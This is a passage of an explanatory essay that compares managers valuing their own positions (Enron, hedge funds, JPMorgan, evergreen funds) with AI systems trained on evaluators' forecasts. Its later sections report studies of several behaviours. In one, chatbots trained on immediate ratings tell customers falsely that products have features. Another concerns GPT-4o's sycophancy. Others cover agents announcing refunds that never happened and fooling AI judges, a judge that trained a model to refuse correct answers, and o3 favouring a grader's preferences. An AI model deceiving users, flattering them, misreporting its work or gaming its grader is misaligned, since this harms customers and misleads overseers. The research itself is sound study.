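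A related finding is better supported but less specific. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) draws on interviews with 13 directors and more than a million pages of documents. It concludes that the board knowingly allowed high-risk accounting and failed to monitor how much cash the 2000 bonus plans consumed. This suggests that Enron paid cash bonuses in a year when much of its profit was unrealized, but it doesn't show that anyone's bonus depended on the estimated values of particular contracts.

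The pay rule is plausible, and it would have given staff good reason to choose optimistic assumptions. Former employees told reporters that colleagues underestimated energy prices in the later years of a contract and raised price forecasts at the end of a quarter. But the best-documented motive in the Blockbuster case is the division's published earnings target, so an agent can have a strong reason to inflate a mark without receiving a percentage of it.

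### What the appraisers did

An outside firm had signed off on most of the disputed values. The reason this safeguard failed matters because independent appraisal seems an obvious way to check agents who value their own work.

One reason was that the appraisers took their most important inputs from Enron. The clearest case is Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company whose shares Enron had bought for $10 million in 1998. By June 1999 the stake was worth $260 million at the quoted price, and Enron recorded it at that value although it could not sell until November. To protect the gain, Enron bought an option from LJM1, a partnership that Enron had funded with its own stock and that its finance chief managed. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) gave an opinion that the terms were fair. Enron unwound the arrangement in early 2000 and later sold the shares for about $50 million.

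Harrison Goldin, a second bankruptcy examiner, found enough evidence for a court to conclude that PwC had been grossly negligent in its Rhythms opinion and a similar one. PwC had delivered the Rhythms opinion after the deal closed, and it was advising LJM1 on the same transactions. It had also relied on statements by Enron's managers that, in Goldin's view, it knew were unreasonable. PwC rejected the criticism, saying Enron had hired it only to do valuation work on "unaudited assumptions provided by Enron management". Even if so, an appraiser who takes the client's assumptions as given checks little more than the client's arithmetic.

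Another reason was money. PwC earned $1.8 million for the two opinions. Andersen, which appraised the Blockbuster contract, also audited Enron, which paid it $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting in 2000. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 now bars US audit firms from selling appraisals to the companies they audit. The ban would have ruled out Andersen's appraisal but not those of KPMG or PwC, which did not audit Enron.

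Gwilliam and Jackson caution that a bad result doesn't prove a valuation was unreasonable when someone made it, because any single estimate stands for a range of possible outcomes. This is a fair defence of a forecast that turned out badly, but it helps much less with Blockbuster, where the technology and film rights were already missing at the time. Enron also doesn't show that outside appraisals are always useless. Gwilliam and Jackson cite Dietrich, Harris and Muller (2000), who found that external appraisers made property values more reliable, and Barth and Clinch (1998), who found no difference among Australian firms.

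### Was marking to market to blame?

Batson blamed the financial engineering that Enron used to deal with the consequences of marking, such as the lack of cash and the losses when values fell, rather than marking itself. For assets whose prices change often, he wrote, proper marking with good disclosure "arguably provides more relevant and reliable information than would historical cost". Historical cost had also failed in the 1980s, when US savings and loan associations kept investments on their books at the original price long after they lost value. SEC staff told the Senate committee that this experience had influenced their decision on Enron.

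Gwilliam and Jackson reply that investors get bad information whether the flaw lies in the theory or in how managers apply it. Both positions fit the evidence if we separate gas futures with active buyers and sellers from the Blockbuster video service, which did not exist. Batson's defence covers the futures. For the video service, there was no market to check the model against, which makes it the case most like an early score for a long and unusual project.

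### Limits on profit at inception

Day-one profit, or profit at inception, is a gain that a company books as soon as it signs a contract. The argument for limiting it is that the gain may come from an error in the model used to value the contract. If two independent parties have just agreed on terms, and one party's model values the deal at $6.5 million more than it paid, either that party has found a bargain or its model is wrong. Observable market prices can help an outsider tell which, but without them the only evidence for the bargain is the model itself.

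In 1998 the Emerging Issues Task Force, a US body that settles detailed accounting questions, required companies to mark energy trading contracts to market. It reversed this in 2002, after Enron's collapse, in an agreement known as EITF 02-3. Energy contracts that were not derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price) went back to ordinary accounting, so companies reported profit as they delivered. For derivatives, a company could book profit at the start of the contract only if quoted prices or other observable market data supported it.

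SFAS 157, the US fair-value standard of 2006, removed the second restriction. Under current US rules, the starting value is usually the price paid, but a company can use a different value for good reason. For example, a dealer may buy from a retail customer at one price and be able to sell to other dealers at a higher one. The dealer then normally books the difference as profit at once, even if its estimate depends on unobservable inputs.

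IFRS 9, the international standard for financial instruments, is stricter. It allows an immediate gain only if the value comes from a quoted price for the identical item or from a method that uses only observable market data. Otherwise, the company must defer the gain and may recognize it later only to the extent that it comes from a change in a factor that market participants would consider when setting a price. The passage of time can be such a factor.

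Suppose a dealer receives 100 for taking on a ten-year obligation that its model, using an unobservable input, values at 92. Under US rules, the dealer records a profit of 8 on the first day if it can justify that value. Under IFRS 9, it records no profit on the first day. It might then recognize 0.8 a year, or wait until the input becomes observable. A salesperson whose bonus is 10% of recorded profit would get 0.8 at signing under US rules and nothing at signing under IFRS 9.

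Both sets of rules also include a safeguard called calibration. If the price paid is the fair value and the model uses unobservable inputs, the company must adjust the model so that it gives that price on the first day. Later valuations then reflect what has changed since the deal, and an initial overestimate in the model isn't recorded as profit a quarter later. Developers could do the same for an AI agent by first valuing each project at its cost and raising that value only as evidence comes in from outside the agent's own forecast.

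This would have stopped the simplest version of Enron's method, in which a company signs a contract, estimates its value with a model and books that estimate. It would not have been enough for the Blockbuster deal, because Enron reported that profit as the proceeds of a sale, with a buyer, a price and $57 million in cash. To stop that, someone had to find out whether the buyer could lose money. A rule already required this, but Enron evaded it by making promises that it deliberately kept out of the contracts.

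## Managers who value their own positions

Enron was a single company, and investigators studied it because it collapsed. To find out whether managers in general move the marks that affect their pay, researchers have examined large samples of funds around the dates when money depends on a valuation, since an honest mark would not rise just because a fee is due.

### Hedge funds in December

A hedge fund typically charges a performance fee, often 20% of the year's gains, and calculates it at the end of December. Most funds also have a high-water mark, so after a loss the manager earns no performance fee until the fund passes its previous peak.

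In *Do Hedge Funds Manage Their Reported Returns?*, Agarwal, Daniel and Naik (2011) compared hedge funds' December returns with those of the other eleven months, using several commercial databases and adjusting for the funds' market risks. December returns were significantly higher than in the rest of the year among funds with the most to gain from a higher figure and the most opportunity to report one. The increase was smaller in funds with weaker incentives.

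They found strong evidence that the extra December return came from funds reporting too little earlier in the year, but only weak evidence that funds borrowed it from the following January. This makes the result less alarming, because a fund that earns 1% every month but reports 0.9% for eleven months and 2.1% in December has about the same return for the year, and so about the same fee. The manager does gain a reserve to cover a bad month, and an investor who leaves in June receives slightly too little. Borrowing from January is worse, because the manager collects a fee on a gain that may never occur.

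Some of the jump may have an innocent explanation, since auditors usually check a fund's marks at the end of the year and cautious marks may get corrected then. But that would not easily explain why the jump is larger where the manager has more to gain.

### Quoted prices at the end of a quarter

Hedge funds often hold assets without a market price, but managers can also influence quoted prices. A fund that owns $100 million of a small company's shares might buy another $1 million in the last minutes of the quarter and push the price up by 1%. It overpays by at most $10,000, but the higher closing price adds $1 million to the value of its existing shares.

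*Leaning for the Tape* (Carhart, Kaniel, Musto and colleagues, 2002) found this pattern in the daily returns of US equity mutual funds. On the last trading day of the year, 80% of funds beat the S&P 500 index of large US companies, but only 37% did on the first trading day of the new year. The paper estimated the inflation in fund values at about 0.5% a year for funds that held large companies and well over 2% for funds that held small ones, whose prices are easier to move.

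Ben-David, Franzoni, Landier and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern for hedge funds in *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?* They ranked stocks by the share of each company that hedge funds owned. Stocks in the top 25% rose by an abnormal 0.30% on the last day of a calendar quarter and fell by 0.25% the next day. Much of the rise came in the final minutes of trading, and the rise was larger where funds had more to gain from improving their own ranking.

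The reversal is the most convincing part of this evidence, because a price rise caused by good news about a company would not usually disappear overnight. But the average effect is small and lasts about a day. An evaluator could make it much more expensive to produce by averaging the price over several days instead of using one closing price. Managers of private companies have no closing price to push up, but no market corrects their valuations the next morning.

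### Raising the next fund

A traditional private-equity fund buys companies, sells them over about ten years and returns the money to its investors. The manager's share of the profit depends mostly on actual sales, which should limit the harm that early marks (estimated values of unsold companies) can do through pay. But the manager usually wants to raise another fund long before the current one has finished, and investors must then use these interim marks to decide whether to join.

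Barber and Yasuda (2017), in *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity*, found that a high interim ranking helps managers raise their next fund, especially when completed sales support it. Managers tend to raise money when their current fund's ranking is near its peak. A manager who valued holdings honestly would also choose a good moment, and a ranking at its peak can only fall, so this pattern alone isn't evidence of manipulation. The size of the later decline is more suggestive, because it was larger for managers with little reputation and few completed sales, whose rankings depended most on their own estimates.

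In *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019) studied a large set of buyout and venture-capital funds and found that some poorly performing managers boosted their reported returns while raising money. Those managers were unlikely to raise another fund, which suggests that investors, on average, saw through the inflated valuations. The best-performing funds probably reported values that were too low.

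So private-equity investors are not generally fooled, and good managers may prefer to value their holdings cautiously and surprise investors later. But, as in Stein's model, managers can still report dishonestly when investors discount their marks.

### Executive pay and retained loans

Company boards seem to have been less sceptical. In a securitization, a company sells a pool of loans to investors and often keeps a right to whatever the borrowers pay beyond what the investors are due. Nobody trades this right, so the company estimates its value, and the estimate affects the profit on the sale.

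Suppose the loans are on the books at 100, and the company sells most of the rights to them for 95 in cash. If it values the part it kept at 10, then under the accounting rules of the early 2000s it splits the cost of 100 between the sold and kept parts in the ratio 95 to 10. The part it sold then has a cost of 90.5, and the profit is 4.5. If the company instead values the part it kept at 12, the profit is 6.2. Raising the estimate by 2 raises the reported profit by 37%, although the loans and the cash are the same.

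Dechow, Myers and Shakespeare (2010) found in *Fair Value Accounting and Gains from Asset Securitizations* that companies reported larger securitization gains when their other earnings were weak. The timing could partly reflect real decisions, since a company short of profit may sell more loans. Boards also appeared to reward chief executives for these gains much as they did for other earnings. Either way, this suggests that boards made little allowance for how much of the profit was an estimate.

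### JPMorgan's credit derivatives

In early 2012, traders at the US bank JPMorgan Chase hid part of a loss by choosing among real market quotes. They worked in London for the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. They traded credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Their portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year.

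Dealers quote one price at which they will buy such a contract and a higher one at which they will sell. The London office had usually valued its positions near the midpoint of the two. In late January, as losses grew, the traders began to pick prices elsewhere in the range that made the losses look smaller. On a $40 billion position quoted at 99.0 to 99.2, moving the valuation from the midpoint to the better end adds $40 million to its reported value.

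For several days in March, a junior trader kept a spreadsheet of the difference between the losses the office reported and the losses at midpoint prices. By 16 March the office had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but at midpoint prices they would have been $593 million. The traders continued to add to the portfolio until their head office stopped them a week later. The portfolio eventually lost about $6.2 billion. The marks made it look much healthier while the bank was still deciding how to manage it, though they did not cause most of the loss.

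US accounting rules require the price within the range that best represents fair value, and they permit the midpoint as a shortcut. JPMorgan's controllers reviewed the marks that spring and concluded that they complied. In July, after reviewing recorded calls and messages, the bank said it no longer trusted that the marks reflected the traders' honest estimates, and it lowered its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. The prices were the same in both reviews, but the bank had new evidence about why the traders chose them. A rule that permits any good-faith price within a range is hard to enforce with price data alone.

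The bank had a separate valuation group that checked the traders' marks at the end of each month. The group had essentially one person for this portfolio and accepted marks that fell within set tolerances of its own prices. The clearest warnings came from other banks and from another part of JPMorgan. The banks on the other side of the contracts disagreed with JPMorgan about how much collateral (security against losses) it owed them, and these disputes peaked at $690 million in April. JPMorgan's investment bank held some of the same contracts and valued them at the midpoint. When the London office had to adopt the investment bank's prices in May, most of the disputes ended.

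JPMorgan paid $920 million in penalties to US and British regulators in 2013. US prosecutors charged two of the traders that year but dropped the case in 2017. As with the Blockbuster contract, the main motive appears to have been to avoid reporting a loss.

### Funds that gain by buying

Since about 2020, a newer kind of private fund, the evergreen or semiliquid fund, has made marks much more important. These funds have no end date, and investors buy in and cash out at net asset value (NAV), the marked value of everything the fund owns minus its debts. Many funds limit withdrawals to 5% of the fund each quarter. In *Q2 2026 US Evergreen Fund Landscape*, Mier, Wiek and colleagues (2026) count $607 billion in US evergreen funds, including $99 billion in private-equity funds.

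A traditional fund eventually sells its assets, and the sale prices replace the manager's estimated values, or marks. In an evergreen fund, investors buy in and cash out at the manager's marks, and the manager's pay may depend on them too. PitchBook's *Evergreen Funds* (2026) points out that some managers take performance fees in cash on unrealized gains they have estimated themselves, and calls this a serious conflict of interest.

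Many of these funds buy secondaries, which are stakes in older private-equity funds that other investors want to sell. Evan Clark, an analyst at the EDHEC Infrastructure & Private Assets Research Institute, told a conference in January 2026 that 40% to 50% of evergreen funds' assets were going into secondaries, as Delano reported. The seller usually accepts less than the stake's NAV. US accounting rules let the buyer value the stake at the NAV that the older fund's manager reports, so the discount immediately becomes an unrealized gain. Calibration to the purchase price would prevent this kind of day-one profit.

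According to *The Gilded Age Circus is Back in Town*, the rule dates from 2009, when such sales were rare and buyers did not know which figure to use. Such sales are no longer rare. Campbell Lutyens' *1H 2026 Secondary Market Overview Report* (2026) puts investors' sales of fund stakes at $54 billion in the first half of 2026, with an average discount of 13.3% overall and 32% for venture-capital stakes.

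Institutional Investor's *The Little Known Secret to the Success of Secondaries* gives figures for three purchases that the Hamilton Lane Private Assets Fund completed on 30 June 2023 and wrote up the same day:

| Stake | Price paid | Value recorded | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advent International | $23.9 million | $29.4 million | 23% |
| Arrowhead Capital | $3.7 million | $4.4 million | 20% |
| GoldPoint Mezzanine | $4.1 million | $5.2 million | 27% |

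A manager with a 12.5% performance fee, the rate in one Blackstone private-equity product, would earn about $0.7 million from the Advent write-up alone if no minimum return applied. Hamilton Lane replied that the write-ups were not really immediate, because the buyer takes on the stake's gains and losses from a record date several quarters before the deal closes. This is a fair point, since some of the 23% may be growth during those quarters, but it would not explain the general pattern, in which buyers agree to a price below NAV from the start.

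The effect on returns depends on how fast the fund is growing. Campbell Lutyens found that evergreen funds paid 92.1% of NAV on average in the first half of 2026, which gives an instant gain of 8.6% on the money spent. If a $100 million fund takes in another $50 million and spends all of it at that price, it reports a 2.9% return for the quarter even if none of the companies has become more valuable. If it later has $500 million and takes in $5 million, spending that money the same way adds less than 0.1%.

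Mark Higgins, a financial historian, argues that funds which rely on write-ups must keep buying more assets to sustain their returns. High early returns also attract the new money that pays for the purchases. *The State of Semiliquid Funds 2026* (Shannon, Kephart and Moriarty, 2026) finds that semiliquid private-equity funds have mostly lagged the S&P 500 and that their relative performance gets worse with age. Younger funds focused on secondaries have beaten the index. This pattern fits Higgins's account, although the older and younger funds also hold different assets.

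If a fund marks its holdings too high, investors who stay lose money to those who withdraw. Suppose the fund buys a stake for 92 and marks it at 100. An investor who withdraws at that mark receives 100 for something the fund could perhaps sell for only 92.

### The industry's defence

Defenders of the practice say that the discount reflects the seller's need for cash and that the portfolio is worth its full NAV. A pension fund that must raise money this month may well accept 87 for a stake that will eventually pay out more than 100. Clark, whose view is milder than Higgins's, says the gains "accrete over time", and Delano's report adds that such early returns are not illusory.

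Shannon and colleagues reply that if nearly every sale is at a discount, individual sellers' need for cash cannot fully explain the discounts. They found eight semiliquid funds that had bought stakes in the same buyout fund, CVC Capital Partners VII, since mid-2022. Where they knew the prices, the discounts were similar. Shares in Blue Owl Capital Corp, a listed lending fund, also trade below its net asset value, and its shareholders have to use the market price.

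Both sides could be right about how much investors will eventually receive, because a buyer who accepts NAV as a good estimate of that amount may still insist on paying less in return for waiting. But fair value is the price for a sale today, so repeated sales at a discount are better evidence of it than the older fund's own figure. On either view, the reward also comes too early. If a stake bought at 86.7% of NAV takes four years to pay out its full NAV, the discount adds 3.6% a year to the buyer's return. The fund reports all four years of that gain on the first day and may pay its manager a fee on it then.

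In April 2026 Higgins and two other investor advocates asked the Financial Accounting Standards Board to reconsider the rule, and the board told Institutional Investor that it would discuss their letter. The following month the board took on two other projects for investment companies, one on valuing shares under sale restrictions and one on disclosures about private credit (Deloitte, *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting*, 2026).

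Performance fees may become more common, because the SEC's *Investment Adviser Performance-Based Compensation Modernization* (2026) proposes to let managers charge them to more registered funds. The SEC considered limiting the fees to realized gains, but only as an alternative to its proposal. Robert Pozen and Emily Gee object in MarketWatch's *New SEC rules would fleece everyday investors to enrich Wall Street* (2026) that the fees would be one-sided. Whether managers should have to return fees after a write-down, known as clawback, is a separate question.

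### Independent price verification

The standard remedy is independent price verification, in which staff who do not report to the trader collect prices from recent trades, other dealers and services that pool many firms' valuations. They compare these prices with the trader's marks and correct any mark that differs by more than a set tolerance. This works well against typing errors, out-of-date prices and marks that nobody else in the market would accept.

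Checking each position separately can miss a small bias repeated many times. Suppose a trader has 20 positions, and the checkers accept any mark within $1 million of their own price. The trader can overstate the total by $20 million without failing any check. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere within the tolerance, their sum would be within about $5 million of zero 95% of the time. A limit on the total error would therefore catch the trader, though it would have to be looser for positions whose prices move together. A developer could likewise check whether the errors in an AI agent's estimates of its own progress are mostly in the same direction, as well as how large each one is.

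The JPMorgan case also suggests checking a holder's marks against other holders' marks for the same asset. The banks on the other side of the trades were an especially useful check because they lost money if they accepted a false price. Such comparisons need care in private markets. Mondaq's *Retail Access Market Stress and the Enforcement Lens* notes that a fund's board and a private fund's valuation committee can reasonably value the same asset differently.

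Verification also fails when the checker confirms the wrong thing. PitchBook explains that an annual audit typically establishes that a manager followed its own valuation policy, but gives no opinion on whether the value is good. Enron's appraisers similarly accepted their client's assumptions. A checker who only confirms that an evergreen fund copied the reported NAV correctly misses the best available outside evidence of value, which is the price the fund itself paid.

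WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Statement Highlights Valuation and Disclosure Expectations for Private Credit* (2026) summarizes a statement of 28 September 2026 in which SEC staff stress periodically comparing model values with market evidence, including comparable deals and secondary sale prices. The statement creates no new obligations, but according to WilmerHale, recent enforcement cases have looked at whether firms limit managers' discretion and properly supervise the outside companies that supply prices.

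### Comparing marks with later sales

A sale provides a harder test than a second opinion. The checker takes a mark from well before the sale, so that the manager could not have adjusted it to a price already under negotiation, and allows for what the market has done since:

overstatement = mark × (1 + market return) ÷ sale price − 1

If a manager marked a company at 100 and sold it for 100 a year later, while similar companies rose by 10%, the mark was about 10% too high.

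Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke (2013) studied the private-equity investments of CalPERS, California's public pension fund, in *How Fair Are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?* They found that valuations were conservative over a fund's life as a whole but inflated while the manager was raising its next fund. An average over all dates would have missed the inflation, so anyone checking valuations has to look separately at the ones people used to make decisions.

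The test also requires many sales. If the error on a single company typically varies by 30%, it takes about 70 sales to detect an average overstatement of 10%, with an 80% chance of catching it and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Many private-equity funds never own that many companies.

A manager can also choose which companies to sell. Suppose a fund marks ten companies at 100 each, but five are worth 120 and five are worth 60. Overall, the marks are 11% too high. If the manager sells only the five good companies, every sale is 20% above its mark, which makes the manager's valuations look cautious.

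The buyer may not be independent either. In a continuation vehicle, a private-equity manager moves a company from an old fund into a new one that it also runs, with new investors putting up much of the money. Campbell Lutyens found that vehicles holding a single company paid on average 2.9% less than NAV in the first half of 2026, and 69% of these deals took place at NAV or above. Managers tend to use these vehicles for their best companies, which could explain much of why the discount is smaller than the 13.3% on stakes that investors sell. But the manager set the mark and helped to arrange the sale, so a price close to the mark is weak evidence that the mark was right.

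Evergreen funds are large buyers in these deals. Including vehicles that hold several companies, the deals accounted for 63% of the money the funds spent on secondaries in that half-year. For stakes that investors sold, the funds paid 5.4 percentage points more than the market average. Campbell Lutyens attributes this premium to the appeal of a ready-made, diversified portfolio and cautions that the funds may have bought different assets from other buyers. A buyer that can pay 92 for a stake and immediately record it at 100 has a further reason to bid high. The recorded value can therefore influence the sale price, which is supposed to be a test of that value.

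An evaluator could avoid several of these problems by choosing holdings at random and requiring the manager to sell a small part of each to an unrelated buyer. Selling 5% of a holding at the average discount of 13.3% would cost about 0.7% of its NAV if the NAV is accurate. If the part sold is worth only what the buyer pays, the sale costs almost nothing beyond fees. As in Plantin and Tirole's model, the cost of verification falls mainly on managers who reported honest values.

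## AI agents that shape their evaluators' forecasts

When a person scores an AI system's advice after reading it but before acting on it, the score is a forecast of how the advice will turn out, and much of the information behind that forecast comes from the AI system. To get a better score, the system may only have to word its answer differently, whereas a fund manager who wants a better valuation has to find a favourable price or persuade an appraiser.

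*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this goes wrong with a shopping chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation. A simulated customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot's data listed 8K for option A, at $1,860, and option C, at $1,438, but gave no resolution for option B, at $1,010. The chatbot told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer chose B.

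Foresight feedback is a score given before the evaluator sees the consequences. For example, a customer who has apparently just found a bargain will probably give a high rating. Hindsight feedback is given after the evaluator has seen real or simulated consequences. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues describe the difference with two formulas. Let U(s, z) be the benefit a customer can expect if the world is in state s and the customer leaves the conversation in state of mind z. State s might be that option B lacks 8K resolution, and z includes whatever the chatbot has led the customer to believe. In simplified notation:

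foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from b(z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from w

Here b(z) is what the customer believes about the world after the conversation, and w is what a separate model of the world predicts. The customer's state of mind affects both values, because customers act on what they believe. It also affects the foresight value's estimate of what will follow from the action. A false claim can make b(z) more optimistic, but it cannot change w if the conversation is not part of the world model's input.

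The study's measure of true utility is −1 for buying something that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. Suppose the required feature is 8K, and there is a 30% chance that option B has it. If the chatbot lies and the customer fully believes it, the customer buys B and expects a score of 1. If the chatbot is honest, the customer buys C and expects 0.91, because B might have met the need for less. Foresight feedback therefore scores the lie higher. A world model that uses the 30% chance scores the lie at −0.4 and the honest answer at 0.91.

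### Satisfaction and utility during training

Liang and colleagues built three tasks of this kind, in which a chatbot helped a customer choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. The customer had three options, each with a price and eight features that only the chatbot could see. They trained two small language models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who talked to the chatbots of two rival shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop with the better service. In the hindsight version, the customer learned, before picking a shop, whether the purchase met the requirement.

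In all three tasks, satisfaction rose steadily and true utility fell as training on foresight feedback continued. The table shows Llama-2-7B's final results in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO trains the language model using a reward model, and DPO adjusts the language model directly to fit the comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
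| PPO, foresight feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, foresight feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 is possible only if at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed, which left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask one of the chatbots about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate measures how often they returned it.

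| Measure | Foresight training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Immediate ratings would have given a developer no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. Participants' immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot but not for the foresight-trained one, so immediate ratings may be a reasonable measure until someone trains a model to raise them.

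### Why inaccurate simulations can still help

Simulated outcomes are also estimates, but they can reduce the problem caused by evaluators' estimates even when the simulator is a small model. Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the same model that they were training. It predicted outcomes less accurately, but training with PPO still produced a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for foresight feedback.

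This is because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Suppose the simulator estimates a 60% chance that option B has 8K, when the true chance is 30%. The honest answer still scores higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.2 for the lie. The error makes B look better than it is, but the chatbot can't increase that error by praising B.

Training can still exploit a fixed error. If the simulator estimated the chance at above 87%, recommending B would score higher than recommending C, and the chatbot would learn to steer customers to B. Errors about a whole kind of product are probably the most dangerous. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found something similar in 814 training runs in which models learned to answer factual questions or abstain, with an AI judge or an answer key grading them. When a judge rewarded a single wrong answer,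 the model memorized it for that question only. But one judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the model it trained refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. The model's overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem.

The simulation also has to show the evaluator enough to judge the chatbot's advice. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. Hindsight feedback would have confirmed that it had adjustable racks, but would not have shown that the other model had them for $180 less.

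The simulation also needs to run far enough ahead. If it stops after N steps, the estimated difference between two policies can be wrong by up to γᴺ⁺¹R/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the best and worst reward in one step. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the policies' total discounted rewards can differ by at most 10. The error can be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps, but no more than 0.13 after 40. For a project that pays off only at the end, a short simulation may miss nearly all of the difference between the policies.

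### Limits and later work

These experiments used small models that are now well out of date, and a language model gave all the feedback in training. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer with people in ten scenarios, and it preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but it would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement were only 75%. The tasks were also simple. A table of features determined whether a purchase was good, the participants were not spending their own money, and no task required simulating the results of a research project or a ten-year contract.

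A follow-up by some of the same researchers looked more closely at what foresight training had done to Llama-3-8B. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how often the chatbot said that a product had the feature a customer wanted:

| What the chatbot's data showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
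| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If half of the products have a feature and half lack it, a "yes" from the original model is right 88% of the time, compared with 59% after training. The trained model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it still represented the facts, but its claims to customers followed them much less closely. The loss of utility associated with statements that were literally true but misleading also rose after training, from 0.49 to 0.89. An evaluator who only checks whether each sentence is true would miss these statements.

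*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gets hindsight from real conversations rather than a simulator. Its method learns from a user's next message, such as a complaint that the model ignored an instruction. It shows the model the complaint, works out how the model would have answered with that information, and treats words in the original answer that have become less likely as mistakes. The method only catches errors that users notice while they are still talking, so it would miss the wrong television, which the customer discovers later.

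Foresight feedback remains attractive because it takes little compute. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users that rate each reply during the conversation. These ratings worked as well as a separate AI judge's as a source of reward, and took less than half the compute. But a simulated user that has only read the conversation can form the same false expectations as a real one.

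### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In its first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

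Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The results looked good, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The test was unlikely to catch the problem because it partly measured the same reactions that the training had rewarded. A bank would make a similar mistake if it checked a trader's valuations by asking the trader again. The expert testers had not helped produce the reward, so their doubts were more independent evidence, although those doubts were vague and hard to weigh against numbers.

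This case is weaker evidence than the shopping experiments because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not measure how the flattering advice turned out for users. But it does show that the problem extends beyond small models in artificial tasks. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would be a step towards hindsight feedback.

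### AI judges and the appearance of success

Developers often use a language model to judge another model's work when checking the real outcome would be expensive or impossible. An AI judge can make the same mistake as the television buyer if it relies on the agent's description of what happened.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 runs in which AI agents handled simulated customer-service requests. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 36% of those failures the agent told the customer that it had done the job. For example, it might announce a refund when the database had no record of one.

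Advani then asked five language models to tell these false successes from real ones. Given one of each, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. Giving them a checklist or the full task specification helped little. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases reached about 83%, because Advani had trained it on runs with known outcomes. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

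Better instructions help in some settings. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single errors into correct runs at a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of runs with four types of error that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the errors. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it caught all of these errors and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Single errors in a scripted task are probably easier to find than the failures in Advani's study, where step-by-step checking made little difference.

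Another approach is to fit the judge's instructions to known outcomes. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used a program to rewrite a judge's scoring guide until the judge's verdicts better matched the actual outcomes. The share of failed runs that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, but that is a difference of only three runs.

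A judge that works well as a monitor may also stop working once its verdicts become the reward. In Advani's study, rewriting an honest admission of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, for both the judges and the classifier. Training would tend to produce such changes even if no one intended them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to produce misleading answers that also scored well on a widely used benchmark.

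Some evidence suggests that models can learn to distinguish what a grader rewards from what people want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, on OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers taught the model the separate preferences of users, developers and the grader, then tested what it did when these conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and more so as training progressed.

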